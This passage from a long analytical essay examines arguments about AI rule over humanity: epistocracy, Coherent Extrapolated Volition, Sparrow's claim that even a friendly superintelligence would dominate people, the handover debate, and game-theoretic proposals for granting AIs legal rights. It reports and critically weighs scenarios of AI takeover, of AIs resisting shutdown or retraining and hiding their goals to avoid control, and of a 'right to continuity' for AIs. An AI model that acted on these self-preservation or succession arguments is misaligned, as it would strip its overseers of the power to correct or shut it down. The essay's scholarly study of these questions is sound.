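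This is a real difficulty for Estlund, but removing his objection wouldn't give an AI the right to rule. In *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan instead argues that the law should bar uninformed and irrational people from voting. Such a rule would exclude people who are unfit to govern without establishing who is entitled to govern. A careful driver keeps her licence even though a racing driver is better, and people can likewise be fit to govern even though a superintelligence would be far more competent.

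An argument from results can also prove more than its supporters intended. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, examines a case for replacing general-purpose parliaments with single-issue legislatures, and concludes that if the argument worked, it would also support handing decisions to advanced AI. Results are a good reason to choose an AI for a task, and voters could even give it an office for five years, but it would be a guardian only if they could not remove it afterwards. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that voters could lose that power without any change in the law. People normally give leaders power on conditions, but if they believed a ruler's judgment was superintelligent, nobody would seem qualified to resist it.

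### Acting on what people would want

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes AIs partly by how much they decide for themselves. An *oracle* answers questions, and a *genie* carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* has a standing mandate to pursue broad, long-term goals without approval for each step. It could act before its overseers had time to meet, and if its goals were good, it would be safer than a genie controlled by a tyrant. But its designers would have to get those goals right at the start. In his earlier paper, Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence could surpass people in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. He considered its original motives crucial because it might also become unstoppable.

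Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed a goal for such an AI that would not depend on its designers' morals. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instruction but not help him. Helping him means giving him box B, which he would have asked for if he had known. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to help humanity in the same way, by acting on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were closer to the people we would like to be.

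He built in several limits:

- The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of people could block a weak, confused preference held by 60%.
- It would need much more agreement to steer humanity towards one particular future than to prevent a disaster.
- It would be more cautious the harder it was to explain the extrapolated wish to the people who supposedly had it.
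- If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would not guess. It would call a programmer or shut down safely.

These limits make the proposal more modest than rule by a philosopher-king, and they give people now alive some protection from the tastes of their remote improved selves. But it is hard to decide when an improved self is still the same person. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle. If enough learning would turn the hunter into the scientist, an AI that served the scientist's wishes might give the hunter nothing he had ever wanted.

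Yudkowsky would not let people treat each other this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's deeper will. He thinks people are too bad at extrapolation, and too fond of meddling in others' lives, to be trusted with it. A superintelligence might be free of both faults, but Fred would have to take that on trust. The AI's power over him would also be arbitrary by Pettit's control standard, because his actual "no" would not stop it.

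### The mother and the Minds

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks that people should stop planning to dominate a superintelligence and try to make it care about them. In a Las Vegas speech reported by Fortune (2025), he predicted that any smart AI agent would soon want to stay alive and gain more control. He said the only model he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Entrepreneur). He wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". TechCentral.ie, which quotes that line, criticises the metaphor as sexist for treating care as feminine. Dahl would have objected to an AI that people could not remove from power.

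Hinton's model assumes that the stronger party cares by instinct. Evolution gave human mothers that instinct, and Hinton has said that he doesn't know how to build it into a machine. In an October 2026 talk in Tenerife, covered in EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, he also questioned whether a protective drive would last in systems that can rewrite their own code. But a mother who loved her children would refuse a pill that would make her stop, and an AI that cared about people would have the same reason not to edit out its concern. It could still lose that concern through an error in the rewriting.

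The comparison also leaves out what makes a mother's power acceptable. Courts and relatives can step in if she abuses it, and her children grow up. People would never catch up with a superintelligence, so over time their position might be closer to a pet's.

Iain Banks's Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, describe adults living happily under AI rule. Vast AIs called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds on which people live. Nobody has to work, there is hardly any law, and anyone may leave. The Minds stay kind partly because of how they are built and partly because they watch each other. In *Look to Windward* (2000), an AI built with no cultural outlook abandons the material universe at once, so the Culture gives its Minds some of its own character. In *Excession* (1996), other Minds shun a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission.

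Banks therefore assumes that Minds are both brought up well and kept in line by pressure from their equals. This is more convincing than relying on instinct alone, because if one Mind went wrong, others could notice. But only other Minds apply that pressure, so if they all lost interest in people at once, people could do nothing about it. The novels make a good case that life under such rulers could be pleasant and varied, but the rulers stay kind only because Banks writes them that way.

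### AI as humanity's successor

Some writers' case for AI rule doesn't depend on the AI continuing to care about people, because they think people should eventually give way to it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, who would inherit the future as children do. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarises the view of Dan Faggella, a writer on AI, as a moral obligation to bring about a superior species and then step aside. Loyalty to one species can look like prejudice if what matters is how much intelligence and value the universe contains.

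David Shapiro, who used to hold this view, now rejects it. He accepts that machines will surpass people in nearly every ability that matters, but asks who decided that people are unworthy of survival, and by what standard. He notes that people are far from morally pure, yet try to preserve many other forms of life. His main objection is that a being's superiority does not mean it should take over. Estlund makes the same point about experts, but much more is at stake here because people might not survive the takeover.

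Moravec's comparison of AIs to humanity's children doesn't show that greater intelligence would give them a right to replace humans. Children inherit because their parents die, and being cleverer doesn't entitle them to the house any sooner. A defender of succession could answer that a universe full of richer minds would be worth the loss. Even if it were, that wouldn't justify imposing the loss, just as a hospital may not take an ordinary man's organs to save five geniuses, however much more they would achieve.

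## The argument that even a kind AI would be a master

Moravec expected people to make way for intelligent machines, but Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, thought the machines might let people stay. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted his prediction that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, found the prospect appealing and said in 2015 that people would want "to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time".

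The outcome Minsky called lucky would still be a disaster, according to Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. Most people who worry about superintelligence hope to make it *friendly*, meaning that it would care about people and look after their interests. Sparrow argues that people would be unfree even if this worked:

1. People are free only if their freedom is secure. Someone who can do as she likes only while a stronger party permits it is not free.
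2. A party that can interfere in people's choices at will dominates them, even if it never interferes. This comes from Pettit's three conditions.
3. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices, and people could not stop it.
4. Making the AI friendly changes what it wants to do with its power but leaves it with the power.
5. So even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people.

Sparrow takes the third premise from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whom he is arguing against. They think a superintelligence could defeat human attempts to limit its power, which is why they worry so much about its motives. Anyone who thinks people could reliably switch it off can reject the premise, but then its friendliness would matter less.

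A dog with kind owners may be free to roam the house, but only as long as they allow it. Humans under a kind superintelligence could be in a similar position, with less protection than the dog has. Other people can enforce laws against cruelty on a dog's owners, but perhaps nobody could enforce such laws on a superintelligence.

### Why kindness would not be enough

Sparrow argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. This is his answer to the possible objection that a friendly AI's power would not be arbitrary, because it would interfere only when this was good for people. He holds that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that the ruler must justify its decisions in terms people accept, and that people must be able to stop it if they remain unconvinced.

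Suppose an AI that runs a city plans to close the centre to cars. It publishes its reasons, holds hearings and changes the plan twice. If most residents still object and it goes ahead anyway, it has listened to their arguments, but nothing forced it to follow them. A mayor who did the same could lose the next election. If a government ignored elections, its citizens might overthrow it, which Sparrow regards as their ultimate check on its power.

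This kind of control also matters to people who lose a particular decision. Pettit thinks that if the state builds a prison near your home, a good political system should give you reason to see this as tough luck rather than official hostility. You can see it that way because you and your fellow citizens share control of the process. Under an AI that nobody could check, you would have to trust that it meant well.

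An AI might instead confine itself to carrying out what people had decided, like a civil service. Sparrow sees some merit in this idea, which he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but the AI would keep to that role only as long as it wanted to. If a prime minister lost an election and refused to leave, officials and soldiers could stop obeying her, whereas a superintelligence might not need them.

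Designers might try to guarantee that the AI would never want to harm people. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican ideas of liberty to their limits. ("Republican" here refers to the tradition Pettit revived, which defines freedom as the absence of domination, and has nothing to do with the American party.) He still counts it as domination, because the AI could harm people if it wanted to. To preserve freedom, its design would have to make it impossible for it ever to want to, and he has three doubts about that:

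- Something that cannot form certain desires may not be a real agent, or really intelligent.
- Even if such limits are possible, people may be unable to impose them on a superintelligence.
- Fixing the AI's motives would also fix any mistakes in its idea of what is good for people.

The third doubt is the most serious. If designers in 1950 had permanently fixed an AI's idea of what was good for women, most women today would want to change it.

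Sparrow also applies Pettit's eyeball test. He notes that a superintelligence is unlikely to have eyes, and that looking into its cameras won't reassure anyone. He expects people to pander to it, as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them, and to struggle to make plans because they worry about how it will react. He thinks many women and many employees will recognise this position, because somebody already has the power to interfere in their lives on a whim. The problem, however, is the AI's power, which intelligence alone would not create. An ordinary citizen can look a Nobel laureate in the eye because the laureate's intelligence gives her no power over other people's lives.

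Sparrow concludes that a concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt any research that might lead to superintelligence, although he finds it hard to judge how likely that result is. He also calls the effort to make AI friendly a distraction, which goes too far. A cruel master is much worse than a kind one, and if some company builds a superintelligence anyway, the AI's motives may be all that protects people. Sparrow grants that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but the benefits would have to be spectacular to justify the loss of freedom.

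### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024) explains in *Freedom, AI and God* that Sparrow's argument matters because, if even the best superintelligence would be bad for people, there is no need to estimate the chance of getting a worse one. Luck compares this to boarding a plane. Most people will board a plane that might crash, because it will probably land safely. But whatever the odds, nobody would board one if the best possible outcome was a hijacking that all the passengers survived.

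Luck doubts that having a kind AI as a master would be bad, and tests the argument by putting God in the AI's place. We should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us. God could interfere in our choices at will, so by the same reasoning we should not want God to exist. Anyone who would like God to exist, believer or not, must either find a relevant difference between God and the AI or give up a premise.

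To avoid relying on any one religion, Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne thinks that a being who is all-knowing and perfectly free must also be perfectly good. This God may never have intervened in the world, but could. Luck considers four possible differences between this God and a superintelligent AI, matching the points Sparrow makes about AI.

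The obvious one, God's goodness, isn't enough on Sparrow's account, because good motives don't prevent domination if people cannot control the interference, and nobody controls God. Nor would it be enough for God to consult people before acting, since they would still have no way to remove God from power. Sparrow made the same objection to an AI that consulted people.

A third possible difference is agency. Sparrow doubts that an AI hardwired to be friendly would be a real agent. Luck replies that most of us could not genuinely want to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents. A perfectly good God cannot have immoral desires either, yet few people deny on those grounds that God is an agent, so a hardwired AI might be one too. Finally, God fails the eyeball test at least as badly as an AI would.

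Luck's third comparison is weaker than the others. Sparrow requires that the AI be unable to want to act against people's interests, and a God who cannot want to do wrong nearly meets that requirement. God might still fall short, because doing right could sometimes mean acting against human interests.

An AI also differs from God in that someone would have to build it, which Luck does not discuss. On Swinburne's account, God's goodness follows from God's other properties, whereas an AI could know everything about people and still care only about paperclips. Someone could be glad to learn that a perfectly good God existed and still refuse to help a company build a substitute. The comparison therefore challenges Sparrow's principle that domination is always bad, but gives much less support to the claim that building a superintelligence would be wise.

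### Optimal freedom

Luck's own solution is to deny that we should want complete freedom. He imagines two futures in which technology has made people rich, decadent and afraid of rivals, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In the first, their own AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can overrule people and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second AI is plainly the better one to have, even though it dominates humanity.

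Luck concludes that we should want *optimal* freedom, meaning as much freedom as we can have while something can still overrule us for the right reasons. Not every minor wrong would justify overruling someone. It would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, because the parent's freedom matters more, but right to stop one from burning a child with a cigarette. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some power to dominate their children, because removing it would damage the care and intimacy that children need.

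The alien example is persuasive, but it does not show that people need a master in other parts of their lives. Pettit's basic liberties have to be ones that everybody can enjoy together, so they do not include a freedom to destroy one's neighbours. An AI that could only stop such attacks would leave the basic liberties alone. Luck's AI could also interfere in everything else, and the example does not justify that power. The comparison with parents has a similar gap. Gheaus identifies something valuable that children would lose if their parents had no such power, but it is not clear what people would lose if they could overrule an AI in their own affairs.

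Critics of Sparrow could give up different parts of the argument:

| Claim | How a critic could reject it | What that costs |
|---|---|---|
| We should want to be free | Want only optimal freedom, as Luck proposes | The AI decides which reasons are right, and people cannot appeal |
| Freedom requires having no master | Count people as free if nobody actually interferes with them | A slave whose owner never interferes counts as free |
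| A friendly superintelligence could interfere at will | Show that people could check it, or treat fixed good motives as a check | Somebody has to show that the checks or motives would last |
| We should never want anything to dominate us | Treat domination as one serious harm among others | Sparrow's argument no longer settles the question without weighing benefits and risks |

A critic could also keep all four claims and accept that we should not want God to exist. That conclusion would be easy for an atheist to accept but unacceptable to many religious people.

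The last row of the table gives the easiest reply to the argument. A starving family might reasonably choose a kind master over freedom, and we can accept this without calling the family free. Sparrow in effect concedes this by allowing that people might sometimes agree to become pets. What remains of his argument is still important, because anyone who proposes a friendly superintelligence has to count the loss of freedom as a disadvantage. Luck does not recommend building one either, and is not particularly confident that it would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

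### Whether unused power limits freedom

The hardest case is an AI that could harm people but reliably never would. It would have to be extremely reliable before freedom was the only concern. An AI with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people would kill an average of 8,000 people a year, which is reason to object to it even without considering freedom.

Kolodny thinks republicans are wrong to keep worrying when the risk is practically zero. In a 2023 book that Pettit quotes, Kolodny reduces their complaint about someone who treats you well to the claim that "there is some counterfactual world in which he doesn't treat you well". He also argues that if such a possibility is enough for domination, then everyone is always dominated, because everyone else in your country could join forces and do what they liked to you. Not even a perfect state could prevent that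 kind of domination.

Pettit answered in 2026 that people who could merely come together one day are not yet an agent, so they dominate nobody. Hostile racists in a café dominate a customer if each knows that the others would back him up in taunting her or throwing her out. Drivers do not dominate cyclists, because they have no shared plan for attacking them, even though they can all follow the rules of the road together. This answers Kolodny's second criticism well, but it gives no reassurance about superintelligence, because an AI that knew it could overpower people would already be an actual agent with power over them.

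The answer is less successful against the first criticism, because it shows that power is a fact about the actual world but not why anyone should mind it once the risk has gone. Pettit points to Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald has power over her under the law and customs of the time. If he were entirely well-meaning and regretted having that power, Kolodny's complaint about subordination would disappear, but Pettit's complaint about domination would remain. Many people would still want to change the law, but partly because of the risk that husbands' goodwill would fail.

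A better reason to object to unused power is that even a kind AI would sometimes disagree with people about what was good for them. Suppose a town wants to keep a risky swimming lake open and the AI thinks it should close. If the AI closes the lake for the residents' own good, it has used its power, even if it meant well. If it leaves the lake open because such decisions belong to the residents, and would show the same restraint in every other case, its power goes unused.

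Luck's AI would interfere whenever it judged this right, so Sparrow's complaint applies fully to it. The complaint is much weaker against an AI that always let people decide their own affairs. People pass Pettit's eyeball test if they have no good reason for fear or deference, and it is hard to see what reason they would have if they knew for certain that the AI would never interfere. Pettit would still say that they were dominated, because goodwill is not a safeguard, but it is difficult to believe that they should give up much to escape this kind of domination. In practice, nobody knows how to establish that an AI would always show such restraint, so the risk of interference remains a reason to want outside checks.

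### The call for a ban and the dispute over handover

The best-known political demand in line with Sparrow's argument is the Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only when scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and control it, and when it had "strong public buy-in". The statement's website lists 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a version of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

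The signatories have little else in common. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists the people in its headline along with five Nobel laureates, the former national security officials Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, and Wozniak. Wozniak's signature need not mean that he has changed his mind about being a pet, since the statement would allow development once both conditions were met. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo.

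A broader coalition made the same demand in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its backers include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which comes from the labour movement, and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The declaration, reproduced on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, also says that powerful AI systems must have an off switch and that nobody should design AI that can resist shutdown.

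The first of the statement's two conditions largely answers Sparrow's objection, because an AI that people could really control would not be their master, though whoever controlled it might be. The second condition, public buy-in, does not answer it. People who voted for a ruler they could never remove would still have a master, even though they had consented to one, and later generations would be ruled without having voted.

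In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recalls someone building AI at a big company telling her that a superintelligence would permanently rule over humanity. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. In this outcome, usually called *handover*, people would live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. Teslo finds it difficult to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also cannot see what would keep people useful to one another. According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), she adds that a permanent transfer of authority could prevent later generations from making their own choices.

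Teslo discusses a defence of handover by the blogger Scott Alexander. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned with human values, Alexander would rather let it choose humanity's direction, and he suggests asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent enough. Even if they could, Sparrow's objection would apply, because people could not take the power back if they later changed their minds.

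It is hard to tell how many people in the field agree with Alexander. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Both writers are critics of handover, and an estimate like this is much weaker evidence than a survey. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in late 2026 that neither he nor the company supports handover, but Williams thinks Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest otherwise.

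In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that not building superintelligence is the only plan that avoids handover without being as bad or worse. He considers the other proposals either worse or too unstable to last, though he would welcome a better one. He thinks most AI companies know that handover is unpopular but have nothing better to offer.

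## The case for a bargain under law

People who reject both handing control to a superintelligent AI and permanently banning it could try to bargain with it. They would give AIs certain legal rights, the AIs would take on legal duties, and courts would hold both sides to their promises. Each side would keep the peace because it gained more from peace than from fighting, so the bargain wouldn't require the AI to be kind or people to stay in command.

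The idea goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651, during the English civil wars. He asked what life would be like in a *state of nature*, with no government to protect anyone, and concluded that people would fight even if most of them wanted to be left alone. A farmer who fears that his neighbour may attack has a reason to attack first, and the neighbour has the same reason. Promising not to fight doesn't help, because nobody can make the other side keep the promise. Hobbes's solution was a *social contract*, in which everyone agrees to obey a ruler strong enough to punish those who break their word. He wanted an absolute ruler to enforce promises, but a bargain with AIs would leave that to the courts.

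Hobbes also assumed that people are roughly equal in strength, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or by joining with others. A century later, David Hume imagined people without that equality, living among rational creatures too weak ever to resist them. He thought people would owe these creatures gentle treatment but not justice, and would not have to respect their claims to property. Compared with a superintelligence, people might be the weak creatures. A bargain can therefore last only as long as each side can still hurt or help the other.

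In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) argues that most writers on AI risk have worried about an AI that carries out its task in a disastrous way nobody foresaw, and have neglected one that deliberately tries to eliminate people because it sees them as a threat to its existence. He had already concluded in 2019 that superintelligence will probably pose a political problem, not a technological one. He saw the task as living peacefully with other intelligent agents when each side is vulnerable to the other, and he thought that trying to control them might cause the catastrophe people fear. He is right that a threat to delete an AI gives it a reason to resist. But the political and technological problems are hard to separate, because how much an AI cares about its survival depends partly on how engineers train it.

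### Why both sides would attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, makes the most detailed proposal for a bargain. It considers AIs that are at least as capable as people across most of the economy and whose goals conflict with human goals. Under current law such an AI would be its maker's property, with no rights or duties of its own, so Salib and Goldstein describe its position as a state of nature. A company would want to replace an AI that shared 40% of its goals with one that shared 80%. Like the coffee-fetching robot with an off switch, the AI would have a strong reason to prevent this. The company would benefit from the replacement, but the AI might retaliate against anyone likely to side with the company.

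They model this as a two-player game between people and AIs. For people, attacking means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. For AIs, it means doing anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs measure how fully each side gets what it wants.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
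| **People leave AIs alone** | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better for the AI whatever people do, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

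Threatening to punish the AI would not deter it from harming people, because it already expects them to delete it whatever it does.

The order of the payoffs matters, but their exact values don't, and the most doubtful assumption is that conquering a peaceful opponent is worth more than peace. War might destroy the power stations and chip factories that an AI needs. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft posted on an online forum, varies how much the two sides already rely on each other. In the first version, AIs help to manage supply chains and power grids while people still run the physical plant. Peace is then worth 3,500 to each side, but an AI that attacks peaceful people gets 4,000, so war still follows. In the second version, AIs also rely heavily on human labour, and peace is worth 4,000 to each side. An AI that attacks peaceful people gets only 3,000, and people who attack a peaceful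 AI get only 2,000, so neither side gains by striking first. These numbers are invented too, but the example shows that dependence could sometimes keep the peace without any new rights.

The game also describes only AIs whose training has failed. An AI that willingly accepted shutdown, as OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic want their AIs to do, would have no reason to attack people to prevent it.

### Why a right not to be shut down would not be enough

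Salib and Goldstein consider a law that stops people from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent but still lets them make it work for them. In their example, an AI that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI would get 1,000 by fighting, and people would get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone. Both sides therefore prefer the arrangement under the law, which seems to bring peace.

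This peace depends heavily on the numbers. An obedient AI must get more than 1,000 and people must get more than 3,000, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to share. In the original game they have 5,000. If dominating the other side yielded only 3,999, no division would satisfy both. People would then rather leave the AI alone, and the AI's best response would be to attack them. Even with the original numbers, the AI is peaceful only while people exploit it, so treating it more generously would endanger them.

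The promise would also be hard to believe. People lose whatever the AI gains from the law, so they would always be tempted to repeal it. If AIs were growing stronger every year, people would also have a reason to attack them before they became too strong to defeat. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the Peloponnesian War, which Thucydides blamed on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. An AI that expected people to reason this way would attack first.

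### How trade could make peace worth more

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs private-law rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Corporations already have these rights, although they aren't human and often pursue goals that people don't share. The AIs would not need to be conscious, since the argument depends only on how they respond to incentives.

A treaty in which humans and an AI promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because if either side broke it, there might be no court left to hear the case. Courts could enforce smaller agreements, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. Suppose a buyer and a seller each get a payoff of 3 from an exchange and 1 if they make no deal. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, so a cautious seller won't deal. If the seller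 can sue for the price, cheating gets the buyer only 2, so paying is better.

Small gains from repeated trade can add up to more than a one-time conquest is worth. If each side gains 3 from every exchange, each has 5,001 after 1,667 exchanges, compared with 5,000 from the conquest.

In the original game, suppose that trade adds an amount *g* to the 3,000 that each side gets from peace. Attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 5,000, so neither side gains by attacking if *g* is more than 2,000. Mutual peace is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. The problem is now one of trust, and game theorists call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts but will each chase a hare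 if they expect the others to leave.

How much trust they need depends on the gains from trade. If *p* is the probability that the other side will keep the peace, peaceful trade is worth *p*(3,000 + *g*) on average and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trade is better when *p* is above 1,000/(*g* − 1,000).

| Gain from trade for each side | Total value of peace for each side | How sure each side must be of the other |
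|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 5,100 | 91% |
| 2,500 | 5,500 | 67% |
| 3,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 6,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 11,000 | 14,000 | 10% |

Legal rights could help to create this trust. Salib and Goldstein want people to grant them early, while people are still strong enough to dominate AIs, because giving up that advantage is a sacrifice and so is better evidence of good faith than a promise. They add that people could override the rights if an AI tried to seize power. That is sensible, but it would make the rights less reassuring to other AIs, which might fear losing their own protection because of what another AI did.

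Human history gives the argument some support. Proponents cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries have less religious violence today, and an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914. Neither side was much more capable than the other in any of these cases.

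Another weakness of the model is that it counts past trade against attacking. An attacker's total is always 5,000, however much it has already earned, so an AI with 5,001 from trade would end up slightly poorer by attacking. A real attacker might keep its earnings, in which case only future trade would deter it. An AI that expected to have no use for people next year would then have little to lose by attacking.

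Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, or giving less weight to later gains, and say that including it would generally just require more rounds of trade. But it could mean that no number of rounds would be enough. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance after each exchange that trade would end for good, all future exchanges together would be worth only 3,000 on average, so the total would never reach 5,000. The bargain therefore works only if AIs expect people to remain useful for a very long time.

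### An AI that doesn't need people

Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AIs of moderate power, which might defeat people but couldn't be sure of winning. People can control weaker AIs without a bargain. A much stronger AI could overpower humanity with almost no loss to itself. If its goals conflicted with ours, Salib and Goldstein write, we would be dead whether or not we had given it rights.

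A superintelligence excels at strategy by definition, so it could easily be in the strongest group. Salib and Goldstein think that even some superintelligent AIs would not be in that group, partly because war is wasteful. They imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side would end up with 40% on average, so both would prefer to split everything equally without fighting.

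The same calculation gives a much worse result for people if the sides are unequal. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources. The AI can expect to get about 98% of the resources by fighting, so it will accept peace only if people keep less than 2%. A small share of a very rich world might still be enough for a comfortable life, but people would have no means of getting more.

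### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

Salib and Goldstein's other reason for hope is that an AI that did everything better than people might still want to hire them. Someone has a *comparative advantage* in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it. Suppose that in an hour an AI can solve 1,000 research problems or repair ten servers, while a person can solve one problem or repair one server. For each server it repairs, the AI gives up solving 100 problems, whereas the person gives up solving only one. If the AI solves 40 problems for the person in return for one repair, it is 60 problems better off than if it had done the repair itself. The person is 39 problems better off than if they had spent the hour on research.

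This gain would not disappear as the AI improved. If it could solve a million problems an hour, it would give up even more by stopping to repair a server. But the example assumes that the AI's time is scarce, which may not hold because an AI can copy itself. Salib and Goldstein think computer chips or energy would more likely be the scarce resource. If chips were scarce, AIs could save them for the most valuable work and pay people well, in energy and medicines, for other work. If energy were scarce, keeping people alive would use up what the AIs most needed, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI might then seize the power supply and let people starve.

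People could go hungry even if AIs never stole anything. Suppose feeding, housing and warming a person takes 30 units of energy a day, and a robot can do that person's daily work with 20. An AI would pay no more than 20 for the work, so the person couldn't live on the wage. If better robots needed only two units, the most an AI would pay would fall to two. Comparative advantage means both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, for example, but their work no longer covered the cost of their feed.

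Salib and Goldstein reply that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors and end the shortage of energy, leaving chips as the scarce resource. They may be right, but an AI with plentiful energy could also make more chips and robots. People who owned land or shares might live on rent and dividends, but an AI that no longer needed human work would have less reason to respect human property. Salib and Goldstein expect trade in resources alone to keep the peace only until AIs have bought what they want.

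### How AIs could come to own the economy

The proposal also has a problem if trade goes well. Suppose AIs own 1% of the world's wealth and their holdings grow by 20% a year, while people's grow by 3%. AIs would own half of everything after about 30 years and 99% after about 60. By then people would be almost six times as rich as at the start, and nobody would have had to break a contract. But people would depend on AIs for most of what they bought, and they could also lose their political influence without anyone attacking them.

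As long as courts could stop an AI from harming people, it would not be a master in Sparrow's sense, because it could not interfere with them at will. But once AIs owned nearly everything, it would be much less clear who would pay for the courts or enforce their judgments.

Salib and Goldstein discuss this danger mainly as a military one. An AI could use its earnings to become so powerful that people would certainly lose a war they might otherwise have won. Their first reply is that in their model war is almost certain if AIs have no rights, so at worst the rights delay it. This reply depends on the model being right. If engineers could build AIs that accepted correction, there might be no war to delay, and the rights would have made people less safe without any benefit.

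Their second reply is more persuasive. An AI with property has something to lose, so a court can fine it or bar it from certain kinds of business. People could therefore attach duties to the rights:

- AIs could not improve their own abilities without human oversight.
- They could not buy weapons or political influence.
- They would have to disclose how they used their computing power.
- They would have no right to copy themselves freely, and no general right to privacy.

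The penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI gain power, since a breach might cause no immediate harm. Regulators would still have to detect the breach, which would become harder as the capability gap widened.

None of these duties would stop AIs from becoming very rich, but a tax could. In the example above, an annual tax of 15% on AIs' wealth would cut its growth to about 2%, slightly less than the growth of people's wealth. But the bargain works by making peace profitable for AIs, and a tax that high would take away much of the profit. People could instead let AIs trade with money that people still owned, as Roman masters did with some of their slaves. But the owners could take the money back at any time, and their promise not to would be another that an AI had little reason to believe.

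### A social contract with AI citizens

The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) would offer AIs more. In *Against Coercion*, she sees three options: freezing the development of the most advanced AI, trying to control it, or making a social contract with it. She thinks a permanent, universal freeze would be safest, but that rival countries would never keep to it. She expects control to fail because an AI that fears deletion or retraining has a reason to hide what it wants, and because people cannot outwit a more intelligent agent forever.

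Her contract would make AIs legal persons with at least two rights. The *right to continuity* would make deleting an AI a crime. The property right would let each AI own its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the computing resources it needs to exist. In return, AIs would pay taxes and answer in court for what they did. People would judge AIs as they judge each other, by whether they obeyed the law, without trying to control their thoughts. Both sides would move towards this gradually as each showed it could be trusted.

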